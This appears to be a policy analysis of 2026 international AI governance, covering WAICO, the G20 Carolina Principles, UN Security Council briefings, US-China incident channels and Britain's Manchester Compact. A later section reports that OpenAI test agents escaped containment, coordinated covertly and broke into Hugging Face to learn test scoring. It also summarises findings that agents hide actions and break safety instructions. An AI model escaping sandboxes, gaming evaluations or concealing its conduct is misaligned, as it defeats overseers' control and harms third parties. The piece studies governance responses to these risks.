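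The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, together with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). No Western country signed. Eight more governments signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). That brought the total to 37, at least 13 of them African.

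WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary by the RCC, a communications body of former Soviet states, lists three main functions: harmonising technical standards, making different countries' systems work together, and supporting open-source AI. WAICO's objectives include widening access to AI and promoting "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" products.

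How WAICO will make decisions is much less clear. The official account of the agreement, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), gives its aims and legal status but no voting rule, budget or procedure for admitting members. These details will largely determine how much influence smaller members have. If each member has one vote and a simple majority decides, they could adopt a technical standard that China opposes. If WAICO works by consensus, any member, including China, could block it. China could also have considerable informal power as host, especially if it pays most of the costs.

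On frontier safety, the agreement's aim is to keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The published accounts mention no tests, thresholds or duty to report incidents. President Xi Jinping was more direct at the launch, asking how people should get along with "thinking machines" and keep decisions secure when an algorithm helps to make them (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*). He left these questions to the international community.

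Chinese experts had already discussed more specific dangers at the 2025 conference. Zheng Nanning, who had briefed China's top leadership on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves. At a meeting alongside the conference, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a statement calling for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. China had therefore received advice on these subjects when it left them out of WAICO's stated functions. It may have judged that most prospective members cared more about access, or it may not have wanted an international body to examine Chinese developers.

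In Geneva in July, a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models, which are general-purpose models that developers use to build other products. This work is happening outside WAICO, but WAICO could take up such work later, since harmonising standards is already one of its functions.

### A seat for the excluded, or a display?

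Supporters present WAICO as a remedy for exclusion. According to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), Xi called it an answer to "the call of the Global South", and António Guterres told the Shanghai conference that "a handful of countries or a handful of companies" could not govern AI. Many members had no part in the G7, the Council of Europe's treaty talks or the network of safety institutes. The suspension of Anthropic's models a month earlier also gave them a practical reason to want another supplier. A ministry that runs its services on a Chinese open-weight model keeps its copy even if relations with Beijing deteriorate.

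Some specialists at a Brookings discussion on 23 July called WAICO more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments, and said it had few high-level signatories and few African participants. They also observed that China had helped other countries build AI capacity mainly by releasing open models, which it can do without an organisation.

Their point about Africa is weak, because 10 of the 29 founders were African. Their point about commitments is stronger, because no public account of the agreement mentions a promise to give any member computing power, training places or money. Yet founding a permanent organisation by treaty takes more work than a mere display would need, and it gives China a place to promote technical standards for years. If members adopt standards that suit Chinese models and chips, Chinese companies will find it easier to sell to them. WAICO could serve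 Chinese interests and still be useful to its members. A published budget and a first programme of work would be better evidence of its value to them than the number of signatures.

The United States' counterpart on trade and supply chains is Pax Silica, a partnership the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI equipment and rare earths. Ten partners, including the EU, Germany and the Netherlands, joined at its summit in Washington on 25 and 26 June, bringing the number of signatories to 24. The partnership's declaration is non-binding, and its first project is a pilot with Panama's ports and customs authorities to speed up shipments of chips and critical minerals. Tanner and colleagues report that many signatories hoped for reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

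Countries can take part in both groups. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and WAICO in July. Brazil, a G20 member, attended the G7 as a partner and helped found WAICO three weeks after the Washington summit.

### What ministers agreed at Chapel Hill

The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and the EU, so its American hosts needed wording that rivals could accept. The Carolina Principles set out 24 aims for "emerging technologies" in general, from research through commercial testing to widespread use, and do not mention AI. A longer ministerial statement adopted with them covers AI in public services, jobs, copyright, technical standards and supply chains.

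The two texts share a sentence on sovereignty that asks members to make their own policies "while allowing for engagement in international discussions". This protects the right to attend a forum such as the UN's Dialogue. It refers only to discussions, so it doesn't encourage members to negotiate common rules, but it doesn't rule that out either. A government that signed a treaty on frontier models could argue that it exercised its sovereignty by consenting.

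The principles favour existing law, and ministers aim to apply sector-specific rules "where appropriate". For a medical AI system, that might mean relying on the health regulator, whose staff understand hospitals. This approach works less well for a frontier model, which may advise patients, write software and answer questions about viruses. A health regulator has neither the mandate nor the staff to check whether such a model can break into a power grid.

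The principles allow new regulation, which should focus on "novel considerations that existing legal frameworks cannot adequately address" and fill gaps without duplicating other protections. For example, no health, banking or aviation law covers tests of whether a model can copy itself to another company's computers, so a government that wanted to require such tests could reasonably call this a gap. Under the principles, governments should also consider the harm of delaying a useful technology, "among other factors", which permits them to weigh the harm of an accident as well.

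In these texts, ministers want trial environments and regulatory sandboxes so that companies can show that a product works and bring it to market sooner, whereas Seoul's signatories promised to test for safety. Sandboxes should maintain "appropriate risk management", but ministers do not call for a search for dangerous abilities in either text. The word "safety" appears once in the G20 statement, in a passage on using AI to compare countries' product standards. The statement also affirms that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs", but consumers have no way of knowing whether a model that writes good emails could also help a stranger make a pathogen.

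*The AI Prosperity Compact* (G20, 2026), the only company pledge adopted at Chapel Hill, concerns jobs. It is a form with a blank for the company's name, in which the signatory promises to invest in training workers "on a voluntary basis".

Industry leaders had asked for different things. Rozen and Whittington report in *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* that Hassabis called for governments to set up safety tests, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed restrictions on open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told governments to regulate actual harm, not theoretical harm. The ministers' texts contain neither the tests Hassabis wanted nor a rule on open weights.

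### Did the G20 reject new regulators?

Several reports said the G20 had called for avoiding new AI regulators. The Star's report, from Bloomberg, described the principles as a call to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance", and TechRepublic ran the headline *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* (2026). No such sentence appears in the principles or the ministerial statement. The principles even include a request that governments give regulators flexibility where existing frameworks do not fit.

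The claim probably came from American briefings, such as the one a White House official gave on the eve of the meeting. On the first day, Kratsios told delegates that countries backing the principles had agreed to avoid writing entirely new regulations for AI. He also announced that China had signed but did not give reporters the text, so they heard the American interpretation before they could compare it with the wording.

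The mistake could have practical effects because, as Stan observes, national governments cite G20 language when they act at home. A finance minister who opposes paying for an AI regulator can now point to headlines saying the G20 agreed with him, and few people will check the text.

### Why China and Europe accepted the text

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said that "all 20 countries" had agreed and that it had taken an enormous amount of work (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). The texts are worded more cautiously, on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". No drafts are public, so any explanation of the consensus has to rely mainly on the final wording and on what happened at other meetings.

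The hosts made the principles easy to accept. Nearly every demanding phrase has a qualifier, and members should apply the principles "in a flexible manner" that recognises their own laws. The ministerial statement also uses terms other members favour. "Risk-based" and "human-centric" are common in EU policy, "data free flow with trust" is a Japanese phrase, and references to capacity-building and small businesses suit developing countries.

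The hosts handled a direct disagreement over copyright by leaving each member to settle the matter through its own legal process. Lutnick argued at the meeting that companies should be able to train models on copyrighted material under the American doctrine of fair use. The statement does not adopt that position, and mentions both "prior and express consent" and exceptions to copyright.

The talks could have failed, as a meeting of G20 finance ministers did that week in Asheville, also in North Carolina. The ministers could not agree on a joint statement because of Chinese objections, including to language about large trade surpluses (Brown, 2026, *China's objections derail G20 finance statement*). The dispute was mostly over the phrase "non-market", which Chinese officials took as an attack on state-owned companies, according to The Straits Times' *China-US spat at G-20 largely came down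 to dispute over one phrase* (2026). China offered softer wording, but the two sides could not agree on it.

The innovation ministers touched on similar complaints more gently. In their statement, they seek to address technology transfers that are "not on a voluntary basis" and practices that "may affect fair market competition", which are familiar American criticisms of China, but they do not use the word "non-market". China was evidently willing to block a G20 text that week, so its agreement at Chapel Hill suggests that it saw nothing in the statement that would do it much harm. The emphasis on sovereignty also fits China's long-standing opposition to outside interference in its affairs.

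TechRepublic suggests another motive, that light regulation abroad helps both powers sell their models. This is plausible, but TechRepublic cites no Chinese official in support.

Nine days after the meeting, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai attacked the principles in the state-run Global Times. The article, *“卡罗来纳原则”藏着美国利己盘算* (2026), accuses the United States of self-interest and does not mention that China had agreed to the text. It argues that Washington wants light rules abroad so that American chips, cloud services and models can spread, while restricting sales of advanced chips to China. The researcher warns that developing countries would get AI sooner but become dependent on American technology. Some of America's allies had reached a similar conclusion about dependence after the suspension of Anthropic's models, though the warning applies equally to a country that relies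 on Chinese technology.

### What governments can still do

The Carolina Principles do not prevent the EU from keeping the AI Act and its AI Office, or from setting up a framework for testing models before release and giving trusted partners access. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's technology chief, said after the meeting that the EU was working on such a framework and discussing it with the G7 (Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026)). To comply with the principles, the EU would only need to argue that frontier models create risks that older laws do not cover, which legislators already assumed when they wrote the Act.

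China can keep its controls on domestic AI companies and continue to build WAICO. Canada, which had signalled before the meeting that it wanted a balance between innovation and public safety, can still create a regulator.

The United States can also continue to intervene. Lutnick said he saw no reason to ease restrictions on chip exports to China. The administration reviewed OpenAI's Astra model under its voluntary scheme for examining advanced models before release, and Altman said "we of course did it". The White House does not plan to publish the framework for these reviews, although the Carolina Principles call for transparent and predictable regulation. After the order to suspend Anthropic's models, developers could reasonably question how voluntary the scheme is.

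G20 leaders are due to consider formally adopting the principles in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026. Their approval would give the principles more political weight but would not make them binding. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027 and plans to seek an agreement on human control of AI.

### The three texts and the ten proposals

The G20 column covers the Carolina Principles and the ministerial statement. For Évian and WAICO, "not mentioned" means the published accounts used here describe no such provision.

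| Proposal | Évian declarations | WAICO agreement | G20 texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out; the trials are meant to speed up adoption |
| Capability thresholds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Published safety frameworks | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Independent assessment | Weakened to sharing "impartial evaluations" | Not mentioned | Left out |
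| Incident reporting | Weakened to sharing information on cyber risks | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Red lines | Weakened to joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Licensing | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Limits on computing power or pace | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Left out |
| International agency | Not mentioned | Weakened to a permanent organisation with no reported powers over developers | Left out |
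| Capacity-building | Not mentioned | Weakened to an aim of wider access | Weakened to voluntary cooperation |

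## Negotiations after the Hugging Face break-in, September to December 2026

In July 2026, before the G20 ministers met at Chapel Hill, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped the closed computer systems they were running in. They coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broke into Hugging Face, an American company whose platform developers use to share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored.

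The UN Security Council soon discussed dangerous behaviour by AI agents, as did the American and Chinese presidents at a summit, and Britain included the subject in its plans for the G20. By early December these talks had produced one agreement between governments, a promise by the United States and China to set up a channel for AI incidents. Neither country had said publicly what would count as an incident.

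### The scientific panel's brief

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first thematic brief on 21 September, as heads of government gathered in New York. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a situation in which people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system". The EU's code has a similar definition but applies it to a model, while the panel's definition covers the whole system, including the tools and accounts that an agent can use. Because the panel's definition includes the word "reliably", a developer that stopped one agent by luck, and could not count on stopping the next, would arguably have lost control already.

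Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, said researchers had long warned that three conditions could together lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is able to pursue that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three had now occurred in a real system outside the laboratory.

The panel drew two lessons from the break-in. The more immediate was that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that safeguards were not keeping pace with what agents can do. Developers could largely solve this problem by isolating their tests properly. The panel's more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they are doing. Better isolation would contain such an agent for a time but would not change its goals, and a more capable agent might understand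 the safeguards and plan around them.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also refused to treat its uncertainty as evidence that agents will stay controllable. This is sensible because one break-in proves that such behaviour is possible but gives little idea of how often it will happen or how much worse it could get.

The most useful finding for governments was that a local failure could spread across borders, so AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security as well as company policy. The panel described practices from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, but could not recommend them. Panel member Qinghua Lu warned that these practices might not be enough for more autonomous agents.

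### What the Security Council heard

France used its September presidency of the Security Council to call a meeting on frontier AI on 23 September, chaired by its foreign minister. This was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI gives more people access to knowledge that can be used as a weapon in cyberspace, biology and chemistry.

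On the same day, Australia's prime minister revealed that one of OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the breach happened in June but that the government did not learn of it until September. No international rule had required anyone to tell Australia sooner.

Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic briefed the Council. The table combines Xinhua's account of their requests with Bengio's call for licensing.

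| | Bengio | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concerns | Catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control | Keeping advanced AI under meaningful human control | Misuse, including for biological weapons, and loss of control |
| Incidents | A common definition and a shared reporting mechanism | Fast, accurate reporting and classification, and secure channels for sharing threats | Notification of incidents that matter to global security |
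| Tests and standards | Agreements to promote AI that is safe by design | Common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks | Common tests for misuse and loss of control, and ways for states to verify commitments |
| Restrictions | Licences for frontier models | Companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can keep it safe | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons |

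All three wanted incident reporting, but they differed on who should be able to stop a developer. A licensing authority could refuse a developer permission. Altman's principle sounds almost as strict, but in Xinhua's account he did not name anyone outside the company who would judge the evidence. Amodei's proposals would give governments more information and add one narrow prohibition.

Clément Delangue spoke as head of Hugging Face, the company the agents had attacked. He suggested making developers share full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Outsiders could then investigate an incident without relying on the developer's own account. A trace might also contain a working method of attack, so a rule would have to specify who could see it and when. Delangue's other remarks differed from much of what others said at the meeting. He criticised fear-based talk about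 AI and said the greatest danger was an imbalance of power between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He proposed wider use of open-source AI as the remedy.

The Council held the meeting as a briefing, and Xinhua mentions no resolution or agreed statement. Any of the five permanent members, which include the United States and China, could have vetoed a binding resolution. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the White House, warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

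Governments were paying more attention to AI. In the General Assembly's annual debate that week, 128 of 194 speakers mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. But a mention might be a request for cheaper computing power or a warning about jobs, so the count doesn't measure support for rules on frontier models.

### The agreement between Washington and Beijing

The United States, which opposed global governance at the Council, had already offered China a narrower arrangement. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion. This probably made agreement easier, since those controls were one of their worst disputes.

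Five days later, President Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed at the end of a summit in Washington to hold regular talks on AI and create a channel for incidents. Each government published its own version of the agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
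| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese versions are so close that officials must have worked from a shared text. They differ mainly in what they call AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese version does not use the term. The administration uses the term for all AI, so the American wording could mislead readers into thinking the talks concern only AI far beyond human ability.

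The talks were due to resume so soon because September had left little time for details. People close to the Chinese negotiators said so to Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television. It suggested three subjects for November:

- a shared way to grade risks, including what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control;
- rules for the channel, covering which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if a government fails to report;
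- a larger role for other countries in the discussion.

The rules for the channel matter most. If an agent built by a Chinese company broke into an American electricity firm during a test, American officials might take this for an attack by the Chinese state and retaliate. A prompt warning through the channel that nobody had ordered the break-in could prevent retaliation, if the Americans believed it. Bessent had this kind of danger in mind when he said the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

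The Hugging Face break-in might not have qualified for an alert. An American developer's agents attacked an American company, so the White House could have treated it as a domestic matter, although Chinese developers would have benefited from knowing how the agents escaped. As of 17 November, there was no public information on who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

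A government can also share only the incidents it knows about. Australia did not learn of the breach there for about three months, and a hotline would not have helped if officials in Washington had not known either. The channel therefore depends on each country requiring its own developers to report incidents promptly. Neither government's public wording includes such a requirement.

The agreement has one advantage over the UN's panel and Dialogue, because the published wording on the channel does not exclude military AI. The two countries also agreed at the summit to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

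### The exchange due in November

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said the presidents' next meeting would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging practices is much weaker than requiring tests, but it put pre-release testing on the agenda of the two countries with nearly all the leading developers.

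Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention the dialogue or the channel.

Trump told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they "didn't get into the definition". He was describing a shared opinion rather than a commitment, although BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented it as an agreement. On the same day, Trump said he would not allow strong regulations meant to control and suppress AI.

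No public report had appeared by early December that the separate exchange had taken place or produced a result. On 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as set for that month. Officials may have met without announcing it, or the two governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange.

Relations over technology had worsened before the Shenzhen meeting. Three days earlier, the United States announced further restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the dispute remained unresolved after the meeting. The two sides still pledged more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account cited in China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026). Sarah Kreps, a technology policy specialist at Cornell University,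 had said in September that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI for global competition, which makes it hard for them to take aggressive action together.

In the Chinese magazine Caixin, Abiri called the channel a good first step but pointed out that it helps only after something has gone wrong. He wanted the two governments to discuss next what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. He thought an idea that had become official US policy stood in the way.

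### Voluntary promises in the United States

The administration was more willing to seek promises from companies. On 29 September, four days after the summit with Xi, developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. In December the White House announced that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026).

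Because the companies agreed to hire auditors, the Accord is the strongest new commitment to independent assessment made that autumn. But an auditing firm that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so some auditors may start work before they know what to check against. All six companies are American, and the Accord places no duty on developers in other countries.

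Companies had also begun to discuss slowing down. In September Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Altman said OpenAI was also holding back its development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Each company decided this for itself and could reverse its decision.

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on common limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The plan combines capability thresholds with a limit on pace. It would restrict the ability of the finished model, so more efficient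 training would not weaken its limits as it would weaken those in treaty designs that cap the computing power used for training.

OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts text. Language models process text in small pieces called tokens, and assign a probability to each possible next token. If a model gives the tokens that actually appear the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

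exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n]

If a model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/256 and its fourth root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Lower perplexity means better predictions, and developers can calculate it on any text with little computation.

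Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected that relying on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

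That last objection is serious because a company could keep a model's text prediction just within the limit and then use reinforcement learning to make it much better at, say, breaking into computers. Regulators would see no change in the measure even though the model had become more dangerous. A broader set of tests would catch more of this, but companies would have to agree on the tests and prevent their models from learning the answers. Neither company's proposal had become a common rule by early December.

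### Britain's plan for a Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham, who became Britain's prime minister in July, said in September that he would use the country's G20 presidency to broker a worldwide agreement on AI. He called Britain an "honest broker" because of its relations with the EU, the United States and China and the expertise of its AI Security Institute. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham did not want to be a "doom-monger" and planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. Trump had called warnings that AI threatens humanity's existence a "HOAX".

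Burnham spoke more urgently on 30 November, when he told a parliamentary committee that nations must "draw a line in the sand" and keep humans in control of AI. He was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better ones with little or no human involvement. He said this had "come a lot closer in recent months", according to CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

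The change was partly due to advice from the AI Security Institute, which had sent Burnham a letter briefing him on the growing risks. He asked the Institute to publish the letter that afternoon. Burnham had also talked to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days earlier, and he cited his conversations with the Institute and the heads of AI companies when he described the danger. The Institute's advice is particularly valuable here because the Institute tests models but does not sell them, while company leaders have a commercial interest in how governments respond.

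Burnham wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" built around four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out:

1. Control: AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Openness: governments and the public hear about the risks, and developers share what they know and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent checks: outside experts can examine whether developers are managing the risks.
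4. Public benefit: AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The guardrails on openness and independent checks closely match two of the ten proposals, incident reporting and independent assessment. The guardrail on control states a result but no way to measure it. For an agent running on thousands of computers, a useful standard would have to specify who can stop it, how quickly, and how a developer proves this before release. Almost any government could accept public benefit as an aim.

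None of the four would directly limit self-improvement, the subject of Burnham's main warning. A developer could comply with the provisions on openness and independent checks while letting its models design their successors, as long as it reported what it was doing and invited outside experts to look. The findings would make a difference only if the Compact also specified what should happen when the experts were alarmed.

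The details may come from the AI Security Institute, which is due to publish "new international standards for discussion" before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on 14 December. Burnham also offered the Institute's expertise to other countries, and to companies for independent evaluation of their models. The offer to other countries is a modest form of capacity-building and could win support for the Compact from governments without their own specialists.

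Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Britain will put an international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, despite pressure from Parliament for stronger oversight. Common rules would be more effective than British ones against developers based abroad, but Britain will be asking other governments to accept guardrails that it has not written into a law of its own. Its cybersecurity bill would require essential services, among others, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Such a report could reveal that an AI agent had broken into a hospital, but the hospital would have to file it, not the agent's developer.

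### The route from Miami to the 2027 summit

The Institute's standards will be difficult to introduce in Miami, because the United States will still chair the G20 and the leaders are due to consider the Carolina Principles, which stress national sovereignty. Britain then has its presidency year to turn the standards and the four guardrails into a text for the 2027 leaders' summit. The prime minister's office has not announced dates for a first draft or for the end of negotiations. Britain could look for support outside the G20 at two meetings that year, the UN's second Global Dialogue in May and the Geneva AI summit in June.

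*«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), an article on the Greek news site Enikos, reports Politico's analysis of the obstacles to the plan. Britain has to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions, deal with disagreements inside its own government and respond to pressure from technology companies, on a tight timetable. Its first task is to secure consensus on technical standards for advanced AI.

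Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who rallied rich countries behind stronger financial regulation after the 2008 crisis. But when Brown acted, banks had already failed and voters had lost money, so doing nothing would have been politically damaging. By late 2026, AI agents had done much less harm, and the Compact is meant to prevent a disaster that some leaders do not expect.

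Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, also thinks that Britain can lead but needs the support of the United States and China, either of which could block a G20 text. Both presidents have made statements that Britain could build on. Xi has repeatedly said that AI should remain under human control, which is Burnham's core principle, and Trump has spoken of minimum guardrails.

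Agreement on the principle should therefore be fairly easy. Independent checks will be harder to agree on, because American officials may see them as a step towards global governance, and China may not want foreign experts examining its developers. Negotiators could satisfy both by letting each country choose its own experts, but that would make the checks less useful to everyone else.

Enikos' headline refers to a "coalition of the willing". Britain could keep firm wording on incident reports and outside checks by seeking endorsements instead of consensus. But without the United States, the text would not cover most frontier developers unless coalition members made compliance a condition of selling in their markets.

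### What governments agreed and what others asked for

The table separates commitments made between September and early December 2026 from ideas that someone proposed or put on an agenda.

| Proposal | Committed to | Requested or under discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Nobody | Common tests (Amodei); an exchange of practices in the US–China talks |
| Capability thresholds | Nobody | OpenAI |
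| Published safety frameworks | Nobody | Only general openness about risks (Britain) |
| Independent assessment | Six companies, under the White House Accord | Amodei; Britain |
| Incident reporting | The United States and China, weakened to a channel with no stated duty to use it | Bengio, Altman, Amodei, Delangue and Britain |
| Red lines | Nobody | A ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Amodei) |
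| Licensing | Nobody | Bengio |
| Limits on computing power or pace | No common limit, though two companies announced their own slowdowns | OpenAI |
| International agency | Nobody | Nobody in these talks |
| Capacity-building | Nobody | Britain's offer of its Institute's expertise |

The break-in probably did more for incident reporting than for any other proposal. In July, the co-chairs of the Global Dialogue had not included it in their areas of convergence. By late September, the heads of two leading developers were asking the Security Council for it, and the two most powerful governments had agreed to a reporting channel. An incident makes the case for reporting easy to understand, and governments can exchange warnings without restricting their own companies.

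But the break-in was not the only cause. Bessent proposed the alert system a day before the panel published its brief, so the brief cannot have prompted the idea. The British government's announcement of the Compact cites the pace of AI progress and a recent cyberattack on Britain's welfare department, which Burnham suspected AI tools had made possible. It does not mention Hugging Face.

The Chapel Hill texts are a further reason for caution, because G20 ministers adopted them after the break-in and they contain nothing on incidents involving AI agents. A working group had spent months settling the principles, so by July it may have been too late to reopen them. The standards that Britain has promised to deliver before the Miami summit will be the first written for the G20 after the break-in became known.
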